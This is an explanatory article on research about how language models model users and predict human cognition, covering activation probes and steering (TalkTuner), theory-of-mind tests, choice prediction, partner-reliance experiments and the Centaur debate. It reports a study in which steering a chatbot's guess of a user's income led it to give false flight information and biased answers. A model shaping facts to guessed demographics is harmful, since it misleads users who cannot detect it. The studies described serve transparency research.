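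## How a language model forms a picture of the person

Two people might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure. The first has just written that her doctor prescribed ramipril last week and that she doesn't really know what it does. The second has pasted in a patient's blood results and asked about dosage.

To help the first person, a model would warn her not to combine the two drugs without asking a doctor or pharmacist, because together they can harm the kidneys, and would suggest asking about paracetamol instead. For the second, it would explain that both drugs lower the pressure at which the kidneys filter blood, that a diuretic adds to the risk, and that someone should check the patient's creatinine and potassium. Both people need the same warning, but if the model swapped the answers, the first person couldn't use hers and the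 second would learn little.

The first person said how much she knew, while the second showed it through his vocabulary and the kind of question he asked. Earlier messages and any notes the product has saved from previous conversations provide more clues. The notes can also mislead, for example when they are out of date or when two people share an account.

Bayes' rule shows how far such clues can support a guess:

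P(clinician | text) = P(text | clinician) · P(clinician) / P(text)

Suppose one in fifty people who ask about ramipril is a clinician, and clinicians are forty times as likely as others to mention eGFR, a measure of kidney function. Then someone who mentions eGFR has only about a 45 per cent chance of being a clinician. The rest include patients with kidney disease who have learned to read their own results.

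Training a language model to predict text encourages it to pick up clues about the writer, because a nurse and a worried parent tend to write different things next. Developers don't normally program a model to estimate who is writing, and researchers have to test whether a particular model forms such an estimate.

### Reading a user model out of a network

Language models often give convincing but false explanations of their answers, so a chatbot's own account of what it assumes about a person may be wrong. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore looked inside the network. They were concerned that chatbots might adapt to people in harmful ways, such as being sycophantic or giving worse answers to those who seem less educated. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and looked for information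 about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

As the network processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In this model the list has 5,120 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of the trait = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here the x's are the activations, the θ's are the weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers set the weights using conversations in which they already know the trait, then test the probe on new conversations.

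Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with people's traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. GPT-4 then judged the users' traits, and its judgements matched the intended labels 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably judge education. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation.

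They added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and applied the probe to the activations at its end. On conversations held back for testing, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes were not just detecting particular words.

The unfinished sentence might itself have prompted the network to estimate a trait it would otherwise have ignored. But a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own last message, was right 91 to 96 per cent of the time, so the information was already present when the network began its answer. A more serious limitation is that the conversations were invented, and a language model playing a rich person or a teenager may give stronger clues than real people do.

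A network may also carry information that it doesn't use. To test whether these traits affected the answers, Chen and colleagues took the direction v that a probe had learned for a trait and added a multiple of it to the activations:

new activations = x + N · v

They set N to 8 and made this change in ten of the network's layers while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each trait, they had it answer 30 questions twice, under opposite settings such as "adolescent" and "older adult". GPT-4 then tried to match the answers to the settings. With the second set of probes, it succeeded on 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the trait, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

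Some of the changes affected the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights. Someone who received that answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

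The experiment shows that these representations can change an answer. The researchers chose questions whose answers were likely to depend on the trait, and an intervention strength that had worked in trials, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### A dashboard for the user model

Chen and colleagues then displayed the probes' readings beside the chat window in a prototype called TalkTuner. For each trait, the prototype showed the most likely category and a confidence percentage, or "unknown" at the start of a conversation. People could also fix a trait's value, for example by setting "male" to 100 per cent, and have the chatbot answer again.

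Nineteen people tried the prototype while thinking aloud. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, could see the readings for another, and could both see and change them for another. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78 per cent of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate.

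That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so alike. All nineteen had a degree, seventeen were between 18 and 34, and eleven were women. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have got more than 80 per cent of these attributes right. The readings were also less accurate for women (58.6 per cent over all turns) than for men (70.4 per cent).

The dashboard's reading of a person could be wrong and still explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female, which he could then correct.

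Nearly half the participants used the dashboard to find biased responses. The same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. But these comparisons may exaggerate the bias, because pinning a trait changes the activations by a fixed amount, which may be more than a real conversation would change them. The answer for a pinned "male" may therefore be more stereotyped than the one a man would normally get.

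Participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Five were uncomfortable that a chatbot was inferring things about them, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of the inferences for advertising. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its picture of them was accurate. That is a risky basis for trust, because a chatbot may identify someone's age and education correctly and still give them the wrong flight information.

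Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the dashboard helped people make better decisions. Most participants were students or researchers, and the study covered only one model, which is now old. The method also requires access to a network's activations. Companies that keep their models closed don't normally give users this access, so they would have to provide a dashboard themselves.

### Tests of theory of mind

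Unlike age or education, a person's beliefs can change within a conversation, and some may be false. Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can keep track of what other people believe. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and then Ben moves them to a shelf. To say where Anna will look, a child has to separate where she believes the keys are from where they are.

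In 2023, researchers who gave such stories to language models drew opposite conclusions. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews this work and reports that most researchers were sceptical. Tomer Ullman showed that models failed after trivial changes to a story, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see inside. James Strachan and colleagues used a wider set of tests, which also covered irony, indirect requests and faux pas, and found that Llama 2 outperformed people only on faux pas. It was hard to tell from results like these whether a model had tracked a character's belief or recognised a familiar kind of story.

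*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 language models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Its false-belief task used the same written stories as Strachan and colleagues. People answered 98.3 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly, while the models averaged 77.2 per cent. When the character's belief was true, people scored 98.8 per cent and the models 89.2 per cent, so some of the models' errors were not caused by difficulty with false beliefs.

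The average is a poor guide to the strongest systems. All 54 models had open weights, meaning anyone can download them, and ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only three of the 54 reasoned at length before answering. Among nine larger models, each with at least 27 billion parameters, the average gap was about 8 percentage points rather than 21. Only two of those nine scored below the human average, but their scores were low enough to account for the whole gap.

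The models' performance was still fragile, though. Between 16 and 34 of them answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the stories. Hou and colleagues also asked what one character thinks another thinks, with up to seven levels of nesting. The models' accuracy fell less steeply than people's as the levels increased, but the comparison with control questions was inconsistent, so this is not evidence that the models reasoned better than people.

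Results on the other tasks are a further reason not to assume that models and people reach the same answer in the same way. In one task, the model had to report a colour label and ignore a word that sometimes named a different colour. When the two conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent and the models' fell from 92.6 to 55.5, although the drop was much smaller for the larger models. The models' stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did.

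When a model answers questions about a character, it doesn't have to act on its answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games in which players do better if they can anticipate an opponent. In one, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned much less.

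These weaker models improved when the researchers made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own, and GPT-4.1 then did as well as people. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a better result in the game does not prove that a model has a better picture of its opponent. The instruction may have helped partly by making the models' play less repetitive, since groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more.

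Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of varying sophistication. The model adapted to them and outperformed people. This is more impressive than answering a question about a familiar story correctly. But each opponent followed a fixed kind of strategy, while someone who asks for advice may change their mind halfway through or not yet know what they want.

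### Predicting what people will choose

Good advice often depends on what people will actually do. Economists have a simple standard for a rational choice between gambles, which is to take the one with the highest expected value. To calculate it, multiply each possible payoff r by its probability p and add up the results:

expected value = Σ p · r

Many people would take 40 dollars for certain over a 50 per cent chance of 100 dollars, even though the gamble has the higher expected value, at 50 dollars. People depart from choosing the highest expected value in regular ways. For example, they tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and to avoid a small chance of a loss, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

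In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models expect these departures from rational choice. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a collection of choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem. They asked models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a participant would choose, and compared the predictions with the real choices.

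When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble that had the higher expected value, but only 0.61 with what people chose. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o had mostly worked out the better gamble and predicted that people would take it. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

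The contrast between 0.94 and 0.48 slightly overstates the error. After reasoning step by step, a model gave one all-or-nothing prediction for each problem, whereas the human data were shares, such as 70 per cent choosing the gamble. Shares can't match an all-or-nothing rule as closely as all-or-nothing predictions can. But Liu and colleagues found a slightly weaker version of the same pattern when they asked the models to predict the shares.

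An adviser also has to reason in the other direction, from what someone chose to what they want. For this, Liu and colleagues used an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which people saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets. They ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet in preference to two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. A standard model of such inferences assumes that people usually choose the bundle they value most, but not always:

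P(choosing bundle j) = e^(Uⱼ) / Σ e^(Uₖ)

Uⱼ is the total value of the items in bundle j to the chooser, and the sum covers all the bundles on offer. An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer the values from the choice. People's rankings almost exactly matched those of such an observer.

GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets. Language models therefore seem to share people's habit of treating others' choices as rational. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why a model's account of human behaviour can look right to a human reader and still be wrong. They did not ask people to predict the same gambles, so it isn't clear that a human adviser would have done better than the models.

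Assuming that people choose rationally can make a model's advice worse. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he buys an extended warranty with every appliance. If the model treats his choices as rational, it will infer that he cares a lot about avoiding repair bills, and it may recommend another warranty. But he may buy them because he overestimates how often appliances break. In that case, knowing the real failure rate would help him more.

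Several later studies examined the choices language models make themselves, which may differ from the choices they predict people will make. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are close to rational when they choose between risky options. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that such models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

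*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models standing in for people in experiments on business decisions were more rational than people on average. In forecasting, however, the models reacted less than people to new figures, which put them closer to the ideal when conditions were stable but further from it when conditions were changing.

There is also evidence against a general drift towards rationality. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered preference tasks more like people do, although large advanced models often gave rational answers on belief tasks. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models playing simple strategic games showed the same habits as people, but in an exaggerated form.

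A model may also make the same choices as people for reasons that differ from theirs. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products, such as a chef's knife. Some questions suggested pleasure, for example by presenting the purchase as a treat, and others suggested practicality, for example by presenting it as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue as after a practical one, which agrees with research on shoppers.

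According to the theory Sun and colleagues tested, people do this because they pay more attention to quality and less to price when buying for pleasure. The researchers could measure sensitivity to quality and price in ten models, and only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A company that used such a model in place of customers might correctly learn which advertisement sells more of the expensive knife but still misjudge how many people would buy it after a price rise. Sun and colleagues did not give the same questions to people, so the comparison is with a theory and earlier experiments.

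None of these later studies repeats Liu and colleagues' comparison of predicted and real choices, so they don't show whether current models still predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Developers can train a model on records of real choices to improve its predictions, as Centaur's makers did.

### Relying on a partner who makes mistakes

Suppose an assistant is about to delete some old files, and the person says they are already backed up. The assistant can take the person's word for it or check first. Checking takes time, but if the person is wrong, deleting the files could destroy the only copy. Appropriate reliance is therefore a problem for language models as well as for their users.

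Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, published in October 2026, tested this kind of decision in 324 simulated work situations. In each, a language model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task to a partner, check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. The instructions stated how reliable the partner might be and what each action and each mistake would cost. Chu and Huang could therefore calculate the best action exactly. For an action a after a history h, the expected total cost is

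Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o)

The first term is the expected cost now. In the second, o is what the model might observe as a result, and V is the expected cost of the best decisions from then on. An action that has a higher expected cost now can therefore be the best one if it reveals enough about the partner.

Of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the best decision least often, 80.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol most often, 99.0 per cent of the time. Sol got all three decisions right in 314 of the 324 situations, while Qwen3.8 27B did so in just over half.

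Some models responded to evidence about the partner but overreacted. In one situation, the best choice was to keep the ordinary contract if the partner had succeeded and switch to a performance-based contract if the partner had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and a still more protective one after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they paid for more protection than they needed in both cases.

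Most of the models also checked too often. A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. For example, suppose a partner is right 90 per cent of the time, a mistake costs 10 dollars and replacing the partner costs 3. Trusting the partner has an expected cost of 1 dollar. If a failed test would lower the estimate of the partner's reliability only to 80 per cent, that cost would rise to 2 dollars, which is still less than 3, so the test has no value because the partner would be kept whatever the result.

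Sonnet tested in 29 of the 32 situations where the best choice was not to test, and Gemini tested in 26. Together, the seven models made 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have had no value even if they had been free.

Yet Sonnet often passed up chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In one situation, a model could reserve routes recommended by two advisers or rely on one adviser's route. Reserving both cost slightly less at first but showed only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good and led to a lower total cost (8.68 against 9.28). In 15 such situations, Sonnet chose the immediate saving 14 times and Haiku every time, while Sol always made the better choice. The number of checks a model makes is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges a partner.

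In 24 of the situations, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that the evidence supported, which corrected some errors and introduced others. Haiku corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. This suggests that a model can have an accurate estimate of a partner's reliability and still use it badly.

In these tests, the models knew the rules that their simulated partners followed. An assistant isn't told how often the person who says the files are backed up is wrong, so it would first have to estimate that from the conversation. Chu and Huang tested the decision that follows such an estimate, and they compared the models with a mathematical ideal, not with what people would do in the same position.

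## The records of human cognition that language models can draw on

Someone who says their files are backed up may be right, or may be thinking of a backup they made a year ago. A language model that has never dealt with this person may still have learned something about how people make such mistakes. People post online about losing the only copy of a thesis. Psychologists have published research on confident but false memories, stored the raw data from memory experiments, and written equations for forgetting. The person may also have mentioned ten messages earlier that the backup drive broke in March.

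Most ordinary writing and published research reaches a language model in *pretraining*, when the network learns to predict text. Developers can add other records by *fine-tuning*, training the network further on a smaller, chosen collection. Information about a particular person usually comes from the conversation. People who want to learn about a language model can consult a much shorter record, the system card that its developer publishes.

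### What each kind of record contains

Ordinary writing contains both descriptions of thinking, such as a diarist's account of why she changed jobs, and examples of it, such as a bad argument in a forum post. According to *Language models and psychological sciences*, a network trained on text from across the internet captures complex relationships between words and phrases. These include some relationships between what people know, want and do. But writing is a poor guide to how often things happen, because people post about the backup that failed and not about the hundreds that worked.

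People's explanations of their own behaviour can also be wrong. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers most often chose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

The psychological literature corrects some of these errors, because researchers observe what people do as well as asking them. A language model gets this research from pretraining, or during a conversation if the product can search for articles. But most articles report averages, and journals have tended to favor striking results over studies that found no effect. A model also doesn't necessarily use the findings it has encountered. Research on irrational choice is widely available, yet the models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do.

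An article might report that people took the risky option half the time. The *trial-by-trial* records behind it, which have one line for each decision, would show whether everyone switched between options or half the people always took the risk. These records typically include what a participant saw, what they chose and what happened next, but not why they chose it. Researchers usually store them as tables of numbers and codes, which are hard to interpret without a description of the experiment. Developers have to convert the tables into text before training a language model on them.

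Some psychologists write their theories as computer programs. ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has separate modules for functions such as memory and vision, and if-then rules that coordinate them. It calculates how available a fact is in memory from each time t that has passed since the person used it:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

The number d, usually 0.5, sets how quickly memories fade. If t is in days, a use yesterday contributes 1 and a use four days ago contributes 0.5, so two uses four days ago leave a fact as available as one use yesterday. An equation like this makes predictions that an experiment can contradict. But researchers have to build an ACT-R model of each task by hand, and the theory covers only what they have specified.

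The Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue started by Russell Poldrack and colleagues, defines mental functions such as working memory and links them to the tasks researchers use to measure them. This helps distinguish a function from the test for it, but unlike ACT-R, the catalogue doesn't predict what people will do. A language model can learn about both in pretraining. A product could also run an ACT-R simulation and put the result into the conversation.

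Information about an individual can be the most useful record, but models often have little of it. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model, which had more information about each person than most chatbot users provide, matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

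### How Centaur's makers turned experiments into text

A record of individual choices by thousands of people could help correct a language model's assumptions about human behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes such a record, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments on subjects such as memory, learning and decision-making. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on Psych-101 to create Centaur.

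In one of the experiments, the two-step task, participants are told that they are looking for treasure in space. They choose one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. There they choose one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly.

If a rocket flies to the planet it rarely visits and the participant finds treasure there, someone who simply repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while someone who uses a mental model of the routes will take the other rocket, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Psychologists can therefore estimate from a series of choices how much a person plans.

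Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's session as one continuous text. It begins with the instructions, which they kept close to the originals, and then recounts every trial in order, with markers around the participant's choices. They did this by hand for each experiment, and included only experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be put into text without losing much information. A session could be up to about 32,768 tokens long.

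They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Retraining all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers froze the network and trained small additions called *low-rank adapters*. In an ordinary layer, the network multiplies its input X by a large table of weights W. With an adapter, the output becomes

Y = XW + α · X · L₁ · L₂

L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, L₂ expands those eight to the size of the output, and α scales the adapter's output. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W contains about 67 million weights and the adapter about 131,000. The adapters increased the whole network's parameter count by 0.15 per cent, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

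Training penalized the network only for errors in predicting participants' choices, not the wording of the instructions. The network therefore learned to predict what people would do next from the instructions and everything that had happened to them so far.

### How well Centaur predicts people

To score a prediction, Binz and colleagues looked at the probability p that a model had given to the choice the person actually made. They averaged its negative logarithm over all N choices:

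score = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(choice | text so far)

A perfect predictor scores 0, and lower is better. Guessing between two equally likely options scores 0.69, and guessing between three scores 1.10.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on three experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets. The second was a gambling task with three options, whereas the closest experiments in the training data had two options or more than three. The third was a set of logic problems, a subject they had deliberately left out of the training data. For comparison, they also scored the original Llama and, where they had one, a specialised psychological model of the task.

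| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur gave the choice a participant made a typical probability of 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama. The gain on a single choice is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in which the researchers compared them.

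The specialised models were at some disadvantage. Each used the same settings for all participants, although psychologists often fit such models to each person separately. For the gambling task, the researchers took the model's settings from a two-option experiment, and its score of 0.98 was not much better than guessing. Centaur leads there partly because its competitor was weak. Its lead over Llama is better evidence that training on human choices helped, because the two networks are otherwise the same.

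Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play some of the experiments, feeding its own choices back into the text. In a task with two slot machines, it won about as much as people did. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked like planning, some like repeating choices that had been rewarded, and some like a mixture of the two, as people's do. Playing a whole session is a harder test than predicting the next choice, because small errors can build up.

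Poldrack, who did not work on Centaur, called it "pretty impressive" in The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well on tasks like those in Psych-101, but they disagree with its makers about how it does so and how far the ability extends.

### Predicting without the instructions

Someone who doesn't know what an experiment is about may still be able to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Many people tend to repeat a choice, for example, or to alternate. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur relied on such patterns. They removed information from the text of the four tasks on which it had predicted people best.

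When the Zhejiang researchers deleted the instructions but kept the account of each trial, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. When they removed everything except the choices themselves, it beat the specialised models on two of the four. Centaur predicted best with the original text in every case, so it did make some use of the text they had removed or replaced. The researchers conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

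The instruction to choose J is the least convincing part of this evidence. Centaur's task was to predict a person's choices, and the text showed that this person hadn't always chosen J, so Centaur was right to ignore the instruction. When the instructions were missing, Centaur could have inferred them from the account of the trials. Neither explanation applies to the version that contained only choices, which suggests that a good part of Centaur's advantage on some tasks comes from regularities in how people press keys.

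This matters for an assistant because a new user has no history of choices to continue, so the assistant has to rely on what the situation means to the person. For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's makers about the findings but had received no response when it published the article.

### Moral judgements after a change of wording

A more direct test of whether a language model follows meaning is to change a few words that matter a great deal to people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this with moral judgements in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Dillion and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.95 between people's and GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios, which encouraged the idea that language models could replace participants in some studies.

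Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, with similar wording but a different meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models, including Centaur, rated both. These are some of the average ratings:

| Change of wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
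|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Driving *an hour* / *a second* out of one's way for a friend | 3.14 / 3.01 | 3.78 / 3.76 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more. On the new versions, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Llama and 0.61 for Centaur. People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

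The evidence against Centaur is less clear than the evidence against the GPT models. In one test, the correlation between new and old ratings was 0.54 for people and 0.83 for Centaur, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A separate test found that the change of wording affected Centaur and people differently. Centaur also did no better than the Llama model it was built from, so training on ten million choices seems not to have helped with a moral judgement that depended on one word.

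Schröder and colleagues attribute the results to how language models learn. Training makes a network respond in familiar ways to familiar sequences of tokens, and they see no guarantee that this carries over to sentences that look alike but mean different things. Nobody knows how people will respond to a new psychological experiment, which is why the experiment is useful and why the researchers expect the models to be least dependable there.

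That argument gives reason to expect failures, but doesn't show how common they will be in a given model. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have trouble with negations and opposites less often. Some of their new scenarios are also very odd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and chatbots will rarely need to predict how people would judge them. The prisoners are a better example, because people do write sentences in which a single prefix reverses the meaning.

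The review in the same paper includes an objection by Harding and colleagues that applies however good the model is. Even if simulated participants were nearly always accurate, researchers would have to check them against real people in each new study, and could then use the real people's answers. This is a strong argument against replacing participants, but a weak one against using a simulation to choose which of twenty designs to try on people first. Binz has proposed using Centaur to develop experiments before running them, and Schröder and colleagues also consider language models useful for pilot tests. An assistant in a conversation can also ask the person it is making a prediction about.

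### Predicting people and explaining them

Psychologists usually want to know how people reach their choices, but a system can predict those choices without working in the same way. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, compares this to a digital and an analogue clock that show the same time. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond.

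These limits matter in practice. Someone who reads a twelve-digit code aloud to a colleague needs to break it into parts, and an assistant with a realistic picture of human memory would suggest that. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, still describe Psych-101 as a valuable resource for training and testing language models, so they mainly dispute what its makers concluded from Centaur.

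*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *ascription fallacy* for concluding that a machine uses the same process as people because it produces the same output. LAPITHS, named after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth, is a framework for avoiding this fallacy. The framework scores a system on how well it matches human performance, how many kinds of ability it has, and whether it contains the mechanisms that psychological theory attributes to people.

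Da Pelo and colleagues listed four such mechanisms for the two-step task. A person updates an estimate of each option after every reward, plans with a representation of the routes, keeps relevant information in mind during a trial, and can hold only a few items at once. They credit Centaur only with keeping relevant information in mind. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but 0.17 for mechanisms, and 0.42 overall.

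The low score depends on some debatable decisions. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for learning from rewards because its weights stay fixed during the task. But its predictions change as new rewards appear in the text, which could count as updating an estimate. Under the paper's scoring scheme, credit for this would raise the mechanism subtotal from one sixth to one half. The judgment that Centaur lacks a human memory limit is harder to dispute, and Bowers's digit test supports it.

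Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's predictions with five general-purpose language models not trained on Psych-101. Each model could look up a file about the two-step task. The models' scores on 300 human decisions ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1, close to the 0.51 Centaur scored with the magic carpets.

But the file listed what each choice would pay on the current trial, which human participants could not know before choosing. When the researchers removed that information, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost the same as guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary models can predict people as well as Centaur does. The researchers also estimated the probabilities by asking each question 150 times, a different method from the one used for Centaur, and they warn against a strict comparison.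 The result does support their main point, though, because a system that knew the rewards in advance got a score that looked reasonably human.

People take longer over choices when they are less certain. In the *Nature* paper, Centaur's uncertainty accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than the specialised models' did, which might suggest that its processes are closer to human ones. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities as the predicted choices. A system that predicts choices well will therefore tend to predict response times too, without working at anything like human speed.

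Binz and colleagues also used the network's internal activations to predict people's brain scans, and found a closer match after fine-tuning. Da Pelo and colleagues showed general-purpose models an example, then had them write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures had an average correlation of 0.93 with real scans, but the models may mostly have copied the example's overall pattern. This shows that a high correlation across brain regions can be easy to get, though it doesn't refute Binz and colleagues' finding, which used a different method.

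Centaur's makers have moved some way towards their critics. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published paper tempered this claim. The published paper describes a system that predicts behaviour in many settings as a step towards a theory. Orr and colleagues think it is a step in the wrong direction, towards a model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

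Binz and colleagues answer this kind of objection with an example of how prediction can help find an explanation. In one experiment, people used the verdicts of four experts, some more reliable than others, to judge which of two options was better. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain how people decided, and turned its answer into a rule that people count the favourable verdicts and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert who prefers one option.

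They then looked at the ten choices that Centaur had predicted better than this rule by the widest margin. If Centaur could predict a choice, it was probably not random, and the rule had probably missed something. From these cases they wrote a new rule, in which people combine the two strategies:

weight on each expert = σ · (weight by reliability) + (1 − σ) · (equal weight)

The value of σ lies between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. Unlike Centaur, the new rule is an explanation that a psychologist can read and test. It needs testing because some of the ten choices may have been lucky predictions. The method doesn't require Centaur to think like a person, only to capture regularities missing from people's theories.

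### People and situations missing from the records

Psychologists have long relied on samples that Joseph Henrich and colleagues described in 2010 as WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Even some visual illusions are much weaker in other societies. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that the data in Psych-101 also came mainly from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and that Binz's group planned to quadruple the data and include a wider range of people. More data from the same countries would make Centaur's predictions more precise for people it already describes fairly well.

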